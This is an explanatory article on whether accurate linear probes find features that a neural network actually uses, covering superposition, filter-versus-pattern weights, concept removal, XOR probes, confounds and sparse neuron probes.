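# Does an accurate probe find a feature that the neural network itself uses?

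## What do a probe, a feature and a network's own basis mean?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a neural network's input from the network's internal activity. To build one, a researcher runs labelled examples through the network, records the numbers it computes along the way, and fits a weighted sum of those numbers to predict the label, such as whether a verb is in the past tense or whether a passage is in French. Probes are among the most widely used tools in interpretability research, which studies what neural networks learn and how they compute. They often reach high accuracy, but that alone doesn't show that the network represents the concept or that the probe has found where it does.

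Suppose a probe is trained on names, some of politicians and some of other people, and separates the two groups almost perfectly. The network may still have no feature for being a politician. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to show that such data cannot distinguish a feature for politicians from a broader one that fires on all political content, including phrases like "The Democratic Party".

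### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes lists of numbers called activations for each token, layer by layer. Each list is a vector h with m coordinates, or equivalently a point in m-dimensional space.

Most current language models are transformers, and a standard transformer layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between token positions. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers on its own, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers that come out of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons. Both parts add their output to what was already there. Leaving aside a rescaling step,

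h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output.

This running sum is the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the channel through which the parts of a transformer exchange information. Many studies train probes on the residual stream, while Gurnee and colleagues trained theirs on MLP neurons.

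### How a probe works

A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b.

The dot product w·h multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a weight and adds up the results; b is a constant. The weight vector w is the probe direction. Moving the activation along w raises the score, while moving it at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. The usual way to find w and b is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability and adjusts the weights to give each example's correct label a high probability. This procedure uses only activations and labels, so it doesn't take into account what the network later does with h.

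The researcher then tests the probe on examples kept out of training. A threshold on the probe's score turns it into a yes or no answer. Precision is the share of yes answers that are right, recall is the share of positive examples that the probe identifies, and the F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The AUC, another common measure, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

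### What counts as a feature

The meaning of "feature" is less settled than that of "probe". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, would count an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" as a feature just as much as "cat". The second, a property that humans understand, would exclude real properties that a network might detect but nobody has named, such as a chemical structure that matters for protein folding. They used the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but conceded that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues make use by the network part of the definition, requiring a feature's activation both to predict the concept and to causally affect its expression.

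A probe is best judged against the network's own features, meaning variables that the network encodes in its activations and that its later computation depends on, whether or not they match human labels. Even a small difference between a label and the network's feature can greatly change a probe's accuracy. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to classify stones as black or white reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Linear probes on the same network reached 99 per cent when the labels were instead "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move.

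Most work on probes assumes, openly or not, an additive picture of how features sit in an activation:

h = Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Here fᵢ is the value of feature i on the current input, zero if the feature is absent, and dᵢ is its feature direction, the vector that the network adds to the activation when the feature is present. For a French sentence about a dog, the network would add a multiple of a "French" vector and a multiple of a "dog" vector. The idea that networks represent concepts in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including language models that represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. The additive model is an approximation that fits some concepts well, and the other terms in this section depend on it.

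### Superposition and interference

A space of m dimensions can hold at most m directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. A network could therefore represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. This is called superposition.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions. They trained toy networks to compress n artificial feature values into m < n dimensions with one matrix, then rebuild them with the transpose of that matrix, a bias and a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Sparsity was the probability that a given feature value was zero. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80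 per cent sparsity it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Versions without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

In these experiments, the researchers knew the features because they had created them. Nobody has that advantage with a large language model, and Barez and colleagues rightly insist that superposition in such models is still a hypothesis, though a widely held one.

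Overlap has a price. Suppose someone estimates feature i by taking the dot product of the activation with some reading direction r. Under the additive model the result splits into two parts:

r·h = (r·dᵢ)fᵢ + Σ (r·dⱼ)fⱼ, with the sum running over all other features j.

The sum on the right is interference. If two feature directions of length 1 are at 60 degrees to each other, their dot product is 0.5, so a readout along the first direction returns 0.5 when only the second feature is present at full strength. A reading direction r at right angles to the second feature direction avoids this interference, but it differs from the first feature direction, so reading directions and feature directions need separate names. When there are more features than dimensions, no choice of reading directions can remove all the overlaps at once.

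### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example of superposition is one that can be worked out by hand, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, do so. Two independent features are each present (value 1) with probability p and otherwise absent (value 0). The network has a single number in which to store both, and stores their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. This is the "opposite directions" solution from the toy models. A ReLU decoder reads f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h):

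| f₁ | f₂ | h | Decoded f₁ | Decoded f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |

The decoder fails only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so the decoder explains a share R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p) of that variance. This share is about 95 per cent for p = 0.05 and about 99 per cent for p = 0.01, and it approaches 100 per cent as the features become rarer.

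A linear decoder can only rescale h and add a constant. Half of the variance of h comes from f₁ and half from f₂, and rescaling cannot separate them. The best linear estimate of either feature therefore has an R² of exactly one half, however rare the features are. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low score for a linear probe does not necessarily mean that the feature is missing from the activations.

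The one-half figure applies to recovering the feature's value, but a probe usually has the easier task of deciding whether the feature is present. A linear probe that classifies the first feature as present whenever h exceeds 0.5 errs only when both features occur together, so with p = 0.05 it is right on 99.75 per cent of inputs. But its score is f₁ − f₂, which depends as much on the second feature as on the first. A nearly perfect classifier for a feature can therefore have a score that does not equal the feature.

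### Privileged bases

Whether the coordinates of h deserve special attention depends on where in the network h comes from.

Individual coordinates in the residual stream mostly do not stand for anything, because the stream has no privileged basis. If we rotate the whole stream, changing the coordinates of every vector in it, and apply the opposite rotation inside each weight matrix that reads from it, the network computes exactly what it did before. (The rescaling step needs some care, but the argument still holds.) Since the coordinates can change completely while the behaviour stays the same, there is no reason to expect a particular coordinate, such as coordinate 17, to stand for anything.

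The neurons of an MLP are different because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. A ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). A rotation therefore does change the computation here. Elhage and colleagues call such a basis privileged. Training somewhat favors features that line up with the axes of a privileged basis, and it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to.

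An incentive for features to align with neurons does not guarantee that they will. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Superposition would explain this, because when a network has more feature directions than neuron axes, each feature cannot have its own axis. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Two features at right angles do not overlap, yet if they were turned 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons would respond to both features.

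The term "the network's own basis" is therefore slightly loose. It can mean the neurons in an MLP layer, but in the residual stream it can only mean the set of feature directions. Under superposition, that set is too large to be a basis in the mathematical sense. No coordinate system displays these directions, so researchers have to estimate them.

The main tool for doing this without labels is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained to reconstruct activations from a few components at a time. Its encoder computes z = ReLU(Eh + a), and its decoder computes the reconstruction ĥ = Dz + c, where E and D are learned matrices and a and c are learned constants. The vector z usually has many times more entries than h. In the standard version, training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the size of the entries of z, which drives most of them to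 zero on any given input. Each entry of z is called a latent. Its reading direction is a row of E, its writing direction is the matching column of D, and the columns of D form the dictionary. If the additive model holds and training succeeds, the columns approximate the feature directions dᵢ and the latents approximate the feature values fᵢ. Shi and colleagues keep the neutral word "latent" because that correspondence has yet to be established. The researcher chooses the number of latents, so it is not a count of the features in the network.

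### Decoding, direction and use

With these terms, the success of the politician probe could mean three different things.

The weakest claim is that the concept can be decoded, meaning that some readout of the activations, here a linear one, predicts which new names belong to politicians. Held-out accuracy tests this directly.

A stronger claim is that the network encodes the concept along this direction. In the additive model, w would then have to be a multiple of the dᵢ that the network adds when a politician appears in the input. A weight vector can give the right answers without meeting this condition, as a reading direction chosen to avoid interference does.

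The third claim is that the network's later computation depends on the concept. If we changed only the value of "politician" in the activation, the network's later behaviour would change.

Researchers have made similar distinctions before, sometimes finer ones; Shi and colleagues use six levels. Lee and colleagues describe a formal version of the linear representation hypothesis that treats measuring a concept with a probe and modifying it with an added vector as separate properties. For models that control robots, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) distinguishes signals that can be decoded on familiar inputs from signals that can still be decoded after deliberate changes to the input, such as swapping the object named in an instruction. According to the paper, decoding a signal after such changes still doesn't show whether the model uses it to make decisions.

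A probe can decode a concept even if the network encodes it along a different direction or does not use it. Barez and colleagues therefore accept probe accuracy as evidence that information is present, but list "the model uses P" among the conclusions that it cannot support. Correctly identifying a feature's direction also does not establish what the later layers do with the feature, and those layers may depend on a feature whose value no linear readout recovers accurately.

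## Why can an accurate probe point away from the network's feature?

A probe's weights respond to the labelled concept and also cancel other features that would disturb the score. This cancelling can turn the probe well away from the direction of the concept's own feature, even if the probe never makes a mistake. It can happen with only two features in two dimensions.

### Two overlapping features

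Suppose a network writes one feature along d₁ = (1, 0) and another along d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. A researcher wants a probe for the first feature. Leaving out the constant b, the probe's score is

w·h = (w·d₁)f₁ + (w·d₂)f₂.

The score equals f₁ on every input only if w·d₁ = 1 and w·d₂ = 0. The second condition makes w perpendicular to d₂, and only w = (1, −0.75) satisfies both conditions.

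This probe reads the first feature perfectly. Researchers usually compare the directions of two vectors using cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine similarity between w and d₁ is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so the probe points about 37 degrees away from the feature.

Reading along d₁ would work less well, because it gives f₁ + 0.6f₂. If each feature is absent (0) or present (1), a threshold of 0.8 still classifies every input correctly, since the second feature alone gives 0.6 and the first alone gives 1. But the gap between the classes is only 0.4. Along w, scaled to length 1, the gap is 0.8, the widest of any direction. A max-margin classifier uses the direction with the widest gap, and logistic regression without regularisation approaches the same direction if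 it trains for long enough on separable classes. Ordinary training on these data therefore leads to w rather than d₁.

Different training data would give a different probe for the same network. If the second feature never occurred in the training set, the activations would be 0 for negatives and d₁ for positives, and the max-margin probe would point exactly along d₁ with a threshold of 0.5. This probe would classify all its training data correctly, but it would misclassify any input that contained only the second feature, because that input scores 0.6. The probe that points 37 degrees away from d₁ classifies this input correctly.

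The angle also matters when someone adds w to an activation to strengthen the first feature. Because w = 1.56d₁ − 0.94d₂, adding it raises the first feature by 1.56 and lowers the second by 0.94, even though the probe's score does not depend on the second feature.

If the network also writes a third feature along (0, 1), the score along w includes −0.75 times that feature's value. In two dimensions, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both d₂ and (0, 1), so the trained probe is a compromise that depends on how often and how strongly each of the other features occurs in the training data.

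### Correlated features and the difference of means

A researcher could skip the classifier and subtract the mean activation of the negatives from that of the positives. In the two-feature model this gives

d₁ + (share of positives with f₂ − share of negatives with f₂) × d₂.

If the features are independent, the shares are equal, so the difference of means is exactly d₁, the feature direction that the perfect probe misses.

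This depends entirely on the two features being independent. Suppose instead that the second feature is present in 90 per cent of positives and 10 per cent of negatives. The difference of means is then d₁ + 0.8d₂ = (1.48, 0.64), which has a cosine of 0.92 with d₁ and 0.87 with d₂. The table shows the results of using each direction as a probe.

| Direction | First feature only | Second feature only | Both | Cosine with d₁ |
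|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ = (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| w = (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Difference of means, correlated data: (1.48, 0.64) | 1.48 | 1.40 | 2.88 | 0.92 |

The difference of means is closer to d₁ than w is, yet it responds to the second feature almost as strongly as to the first. A threshold halfway between the class means, at 1.44, only just separates the two classes. With a little noise, accuracy on inputs that contain exactly one of the features would fall close to chance. Those inputs make up 10 per cent of this dataset, so overall accuracy would still be about 95 per cent.

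### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem before interpretability researchers did. They train linear classifiers on recordings from many sensors, but a large weight doesn't necessarily mean that the sensor picks up the brain process of interest, and a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give a simple example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One channel records the signal plus a heartbeat, and a second channel records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The second channel gets as large a weight as the first, although it contains no signal.

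They call the weight vector a filter and the vector by which the signal appears in the data a pattern. These correspond to a reading direction and a feature direction. For a single probe, their formula for turning a filter into a pattern is

a = Σw / Var(w·h),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The product Σw is the covariance of each coordinate with the probe's score, so the pattern shows how the activations change, on average, as the score rises.

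In the two-feature example, suppose each feature is present half of the time, independently of the other. Then Σ has rows (0.34, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.16), and Σw = (0.25, 0). The score equals f₁, whose variance is 0.25, so a = (1, 0). This is d₁, even though w points 37 degrees away from it.

If the features are correlated as before, the rows of Σ become (0.58, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.16), and the same calculation gives a = (1.48, 0.64). This is again the difference of means, because the score of a perfect probe equals the label, and the covariance of the activations with a 0/1 label is always the difference of means times the label's variance. The pattern is still a blend of d₁ and d₂, even though the probe reads f₁ without error.

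Haufe and colleagues accept that correlated processes stay mixed in every method they discuss, and that data analysis cannot show whether a correlation comes from the brain or from a badly designed experiment. They still prefer patterns to filters because a filter can also put large weights on channels unrelated to any process of interest. They simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, each containing a weak signal, a strong distractor and noise. The weights from logistic regression correlated with the true pattern at only 0.44, or at 0.65 and 0.76 with two kinds of regularisation. Converting the weights to patterns raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99. The signal and the distractor were independent, which is the favourable case for the conversion, so the simulation does not test how well it works when they are correlated.

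Regularisation can simplify a filter, but it does not turn the filter into a pattern. A filter can have few nonzero weights even when the signal it extracts is spread over many channels, or many nonzero weights when the signal is confined to one.

### Cosine similarity depends on the coordinates

The figure of 37 degrees is meaningful only if angles in activation space are. Rotating all the coordinates of the residual stream leaves the computation unchanged if the weight matrices change to match. Ignoring normalisation layers, the same is true of any invertible matrix A, including one that stretches or skews the space. If we multiply everything written to the stream by A, and each matrix that reads from it by the inverse of A, every later layer receives the same input as before.

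Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that feature directions and probes transform differently under this change. A feature direction d becomes Ad, while a probe's weights w have to become (A⁻¹)ᵀw for the probe to keep giving the same scores. The dot product w·d stays the same, but the cosine between w and d can change.

If the matrix A has rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), it sends d₁ to (1, 0) and d₂ to (0, 1), and the probe's weights become (1, 0). The cosine between probe and feature rises from 0.8 to 1. If A instead divides the second coordinate by four, d₁ stays at (1, 0), the weights become (1, −3) and the cosine falls to 0.32. In the original and both transformed versions, the network computes the same function, the probe gives the same scores, and w·d₁ is 1.

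How much this matters depends on where the researcher reads the activations. Most transformers rescale the residual stream by its overall size before each layer, so stretching some coordinates would change the result. The coordinate changes that preserve the network's behavior are therefore mainly rotations, which also preserve cosines, so angles in the residual stream are less arbitrary than the example suggests. Inside an attention module, however, the network compares query and key vectors only through their dot products. In standard attention, any invertible matrix can transform the queries if the keys are transformed to keep those dot products the same. Yao and colleagues conclude that cosines between keys are not properties of the function that the model computes.

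Yao and colleagues agree that the angles in one particular set of trained weights are facts about the network people actually use. But they want evidence that an angle is stable across training runs before anyone draws a more general conclusion from it. They also object to the common practice of comparing probes and steering vectors by cosine. Researchers store both as lists of the same length, but a probe is a vector for reading and a steering vector is one for adding. Comparing them requires an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and the ordinary dot product is only one choice.

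Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose a different one. A language model scores each possible next token by the dot product of its final activation with a vector for that token, called the unembedding vector. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) spells out why the output cannot settle the geometry: an invertible matrix can transform the unembedding vectors, with the opposite change to the activations, and every output probability stays the same. Park and colleagues choose among these equivalent geometries by meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. A word's language (English or French) and its male or female meaning are an example, since all four combinations exist: *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine*. Their causal inner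 product makes the directions of such concepts perpendicular. Park and colleagues estimate it as

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′,

where γ and γ′ are vectors in the unembedding space and Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary.

In the two-feature example, let M be the matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125), and use uᵀMv as the inner product of u and v. Then d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular, and Md₁ = w. The new inner product of an activation with d₁ therefore gives the same number as the old probe, so the feature and its best probe now point the same way. Up to a constant factor, M is the inverse of the activation covariance when the two features are independent and equally common. If the features are correlated, the inverse covariance no longer makes d₁ and d₂ perpendicular, so this kind of inner product relies on the same independence that made the difference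 of means work.

Critics doubt that the perpendicular directions reveal much about language models. According to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, the orthogonality that the proposal's supporters report appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, and multiplying by an inverse covariance can add to the effect. A causal inner product may still be a sensible convention for comparing probes with steering vectors, but finding that two concepts are perpendicular under it is weak evidence that the network treats them as separate.

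### Probes that use features they do not need

In the two-feature example, w differs from d₁ because it has to cancel an overlapping feature. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use other features even when no features overlap and the concept's own features are enough for 100 per cent accuracy.

Their Lemma 3.1 starts from conditions that seem ideal for a probe. The representation is disentangled: some coordinates contain only the concept's features, and the rest contain only features for another task. The concept's coordinates perfectly separate the positive and negative examples. Now consider the best max-margin probe that uses only those coordinates. The lemma also assumes that the other task's features separate the labels of the examples closest to this probe's boundary, though they can be useless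 on the rest of the data. Under these conditions, according to the lemma, a max-margin probe with access to all coordinates gives the other task's features nonzero weight.

The proof shows that the clean probe can always be improved. Let the margin points lie at distance m from its boundary, and tilt the probe by a small angle θ towards the direction in which the other features separate them. A margin point's distance becomes

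m cos θ + c sin θ,

where c is a positive number, because the other features are on the right side for all of these points. For small θ, the second term gains about cθ, while the first loses only about mθ²/2. The gain is larger if the tilt is small enough. Examples farther from the boundary may lose some distance, but they have distance to spare. The margin therefore grows, and the clean probe cannot be the max-margin one.

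For example, suppose d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), and the feature values are graded and centred on zero. The positives are (1, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), and the negatives are (−1, −0.5) and (−2, 0.5). The first coordinate alone classifies them perfectly, with a margin of 1. The second coordinate is uncorrelated with the label, but it agrees with the label on the two points nearest the boundary. The max-margin direction is therefore (1, 0.5), which has a margin of 1.12 and lies about 27 degrees from the concept's direction, d₁.

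Balancing the dataset so that the other features are uncorrelated with the label overall is therefore not enough to keep the probe from using them. The lemma's assumption about the other features concerns only a small set of hard examples, the margin points, and is easy to satisfy in a high-dimensional space. With D coordinates, a hyperplane through the origin can separate up to D points in general position, whatever their labels. A language model's activations have thousands of coordinates, so a few dozen margin points will almost always meet the assumption. When the concept has only one coordinate, Kumar and colleagues prove that the lemma's assumptions are necessary as well as sufficient. However, the lemma puts no lower limit on the weight the probe gives the other features, and in a given probe that weight could be negligible.

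### Removing the probe direction damages other features

The tilt affects attempts to delete a concept from a representation, for example to stop a hiring model from using gender. A common method is to train a probe for the concept and then remove every activation's component along the probe direction. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) repeats this with new probes until no linear probe can find the concept.

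Applied to the probe w = (1, −0.75) in the original coordinates, one step turns d₁ into (0.36, 0.48), which is 0.6d₂, and leaves d₂ unchanged. Every activation becomes

(0.6f₁ + f₂)d₂.

The first feature is still present but is now mixed into the second. A later part of the network that used to read f₂ exactly would now receive f₂ + 0.6f₁. Although the probe was perfect, removing its direction failed to delete the concept and corrupted an unrelated feature.

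In that example the damage comes from overlapping directions. Kumar and colleagues show that it also occurs in a disentangled representation, because the max-margin probe is tilted. The first projection mixes the concept's features with the others, and later projections cannot undo this. As long as new probes point in new directions, each further step shrinks the activations, and enough steps can remove all the information in them. They give the example of a profession classifier that ignores gender. One projection along a tilted gender probe, intended to make the classifier fair, can make it unfair by putting two people with the same profession but different genders on opposite sides of its boundary.

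Experiments on natural language inference, sentiment, mentions in tweets and synthetic data agreed with the theory. INLP removed more of the main task's own features as the correlation between the concept and the task grew stronger, until the classifier was guessing at random. Amnesic probing removes a concept with INLP and treats a fall in the network's accuracy as evidence that the network was using the concept. Kumar and colleagues conclude that accuracy can also fall because the projection damaged something else.

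### Probes for the XOR of unrelated features

In large language models, a probe can find a concept that nobody expected the network to represent. One example is the exclusive or (XOR) of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is present. If activations contained only f₁d₁ + f₂d₂, no linear probe could classify it perfectly. The four possible activations would form the corners of a parallelogram, with XOR true at two opposite corners, and a straight line can put at most three corners on the correct side. If all four combinations were equally common, the best possible accuracy would be 75 per cent.

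Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, found probes that did far better than this in Meta's language model LLaMA-2-13B. The inputs were 1,500 statements about which country a city is in and 1,500 negated versions. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Marks trained logistic regression on the 5,120 residual-stream coordinates at layer 14, taken at the final full stop. He used 80 per cent of the statements for training and the rest for testing. The probe for "begins with Alice XOR contains *not*" was close to perfect. So were probes for XORs in other inputs, such as random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". Computing such combinations has no obvious benefit for the network.

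Training must have contributed something to the result, because chance structure in a high-dimensional space does not seem to explain it. When Marks shuffled the model's weights and repeated the experiment, probes could still distinguish Alice from Bob, but the XOR probe's accuracy did not exceed 75 per cent.

A reply to the post suggested that interference plays a part, meaning that the network might compute each feature slightly differently when the other is present. Suppose that when both features occur, the activation is d₁ + d₂ + e, where e is a small vector at right angles to d₁ and d₂. Since XOR equals f₁ + f₂ − 2f₁f₂, a probe with weights w needs only w·d₁ = w·d₂ = 1 and w·e = −2. If e has length 0.01, the probe needs a component of length 200 along it, which ordinary probe training allows unless regularisation is strong. The probe could then reach perfect accuracy by magnifying a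 tiny, systematic side effect. The variance of the activations fits this account. Principal components rank directions by variance, and "Alice" and *not* lay along the third and first, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth on. Marks leaned towards a related explanation, in which a probe adds up weak signals from many features that each correlate slightly with the XOR.

It is unclear how general the finding is. One commenter tried the experiment on an unnamed internal model with product reviews. The probes scored above 90 per cent on the separate features but no more than 75 per cent on their XOR, though the commenter had low confidence in the result. Another reported that XOR probes on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, passed 75 per cent only in the last layer at one stage of training. Some of Marks's control probes also scored below 50 per cent. Marks attributed this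 to how a small dataset had been divided, and a rerun with 10,000 inputs was meant to rule this out. The flaw makes the controls noisier but does not explain the near-perfect XOR probes.

If networks do contain such directions, a feature that never varies in the training data can still affect a probe. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a feature a on data in which another feature b is always false. Then a and a XOR b are identical, and the probe gives weight to both. When b becomes true, the XOR part reverses its sign. If the two directions are perpendicular, with a contributing ±s along one and the XOR ±t along the other, a max-margin probe weights them by s and t. Its score is then ±(s² + t²) in training and ±(s² − t²) once b is true. If s = t, the new score is always zero and the probe can't tell whether a is true. If s is twice t, the score shrinks from ±5t² to ±3t², but every answer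 is still right. Marks found that a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked on "Bob" statements, which suggests that XOR directions are usually the weaker ones. Transfer from plain statements to negated ones worked less well.

### Task format in place of reasoning

A confound is a property that varies with the label. If the two match on every input, any probe predicts both with the same accuracy, so accuracy can't be used to tell them apart. In the two-feature example, f₁ would equal f₂ on every input. The activations would take only two values, 0 and d₁ + d₂, and a probe that read only the second feature would classify the first perfectly.

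Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* that this happens when researchers look for separate representations of deductive reasoning (from rules), inductive reasoning (from examples) and abductive reasoning (to the best explanation). They gave the open-weight model Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction. Each question's label was the benchmark it came from. Logistic regression on the last input token's activations at layer 32 of 40 reached 100 per cent cross-validated accuracy.

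A probe for the source benchmark necessarily scored 100 per cent too, because each reasoning type corresponded to a single benchmark. The benchmarks differed in format, since αNLI offers two answer options and the others four. But the probe remained almost perfect when Sahoo and colleagues kept only the two benchmarks with four options, so vocabulary, subject matter and style are also possible cues.

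In their main test, Sahoo and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted each activation from the source benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response, then trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy dropped to about 33.5 per cent, against a chance level of 33.3. The test cannot support their conclusion that format explains the entire separation, because removing the source also removes the reasoning label. A regression on the source subtracts each benchmark's mean activation, which leaves every class with the same mean. The best weights for logistic regression are then zero, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the network had a feature for deduction. Sahoo and colleagues concede that the procedure may remove real signal along with format, and they leave a milder version, which would remove only option count and length, for future work.

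In addition to the probe, one test compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the intended type in 42.5 per cent of cases. Another test steered the model along the difference between the mean activations of two types, using at most 15 questions that the model had got wrong. This corrected 40.0 per cent of the answers, while 20 random directions of the same size corrected 31.7 per cent on average. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the targeted one, which gives p = 6/21, or 0.286. With so few questions, the test could easily have missed a modest real effect.

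The experiment is therefore good evidence that 100 per cent probe accuracy does not justify inferring a reasoning feature, but it does little to show that the model lacks one. Finding out whether it has one would require data in which the type of reasoning varies but the format stays the same, such as different kinds of question from a single benchmark.

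## What does a probe limited to a few neurons establish?

A dense probe can use its thousands of weights to cancel overlapping features, magnify faint side effects and add up weak correlations. A k-sparse probe has far fewer weights to use, since it is a linear probe that gives a nonzero weight to at most k neurons. With k = 1, it is a threshold on one neuron's activation.

In the founding study of this method on language models, Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, which are open models from the research group EleutherAI with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a passage, parts of speech, two-word phrases, LaTeX formatting and facts about people.

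### Choosing the neurons

The hard part is deciding which k neurons to use. Each layer of the largest Pythia model in the study has 16,384 neurons, which makes about 730 billion possible sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues compared several shortcuts, including these:

- **Mean difference.** Keep the k neurons whose mean activations differ most between positive and negative examples. This takes a fraction of a second. It scores every neuron separately, so it may pick several that carry the same information.
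- **Adaptive thresholding.** Train a probe on many neurons, drop those with the smallest weights, retrain, and repeat until k are left.
- **Optimal sparse probing.** Use a solver that searches for the best classifier with k neurons and proves that no other set does better on the training objective. This is practical only for small k.

With either method, they then fitted a new logistic regression to the chosen neurons and measured its F1 score on held-out examples. Repeating this for smaller and smaller k shows how concentrated the information is. If the score stays high down to k = 1, a single neuron is enough to decode the label. Probes for false statements, by contrast, did poorly with few neurons and kept improving until about k = 1,024, where accuracy reached 90 per cent in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that these probes picked up a diffuse pattern of surprise at unexpected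 words rather than a feature for falsehood.

The method of selecting neurons made little difference to the scores. Averaged over models and features, single neurons chosen by mean difference scored 0.832 and those from the optimal search scored 0.831. With eight neurons, the scores were 0.890 and 0.902. The "optimal" search was not guaranteed to find the best neurons, because the solver searched only the 50 with the largest mean differences and often ran out of time. Eight random neurons scored 0.755, so a sparse probe's score is hard to interpret without a random baseline. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) and *Beyond SAEs* (2026) apply similar sparse probes to the latents of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons.

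There were two reasons to expect sparse probes to come closer to the network's own units. First, MLP neurons form a privileged basis, so a single neuron is at least a direction that the network processes as a unit. Second, a probe with a handful of weights can't combine hundreds of tiny signals into a classifier, as a dense probe for an XOR might. In the early layers of the one-billion-parameter Pythia, the 50 best neurons for recognising two-word phrases did beat the 50 best directions made by randomly mixing neurons. But even when a probe finds a real unit of the network, the probe's label for that unit can be wrong.

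### Three neurons for "social security"

The Pythia models receive "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something that neither word means alone. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to 21 such phrases. For each phrase, they collected 2,000 snippets that ended with it, 4,000 that ended with its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that ended with its second word preceded by a different word. For every phrase, they found many individual neurons that each separated the snippets ending with the phrase from the others almost perfectly.

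On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and to "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant". Looking only at the strongest activations would have hidden this variety, because 16 of that neuron's top 20 examples in a sample of 10 billion tokens were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

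Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security", though each also responded to other phrases, sometimes more strongly. The sum of the three activations did much better than any one neuron, separating "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed.

Several neurons can together detect a phrase that each detects poorly alone. Suppose each of three neurons outputs 1 for "social security" and for a hundred other phrases, and 0 otherwise, and that no other phrase activates more than one of them. Any single neuron is a poor detector because it responds equally to 101 phrases, but the sum of all three is 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else. Other phrases cannot combine to raise the sum, because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token.

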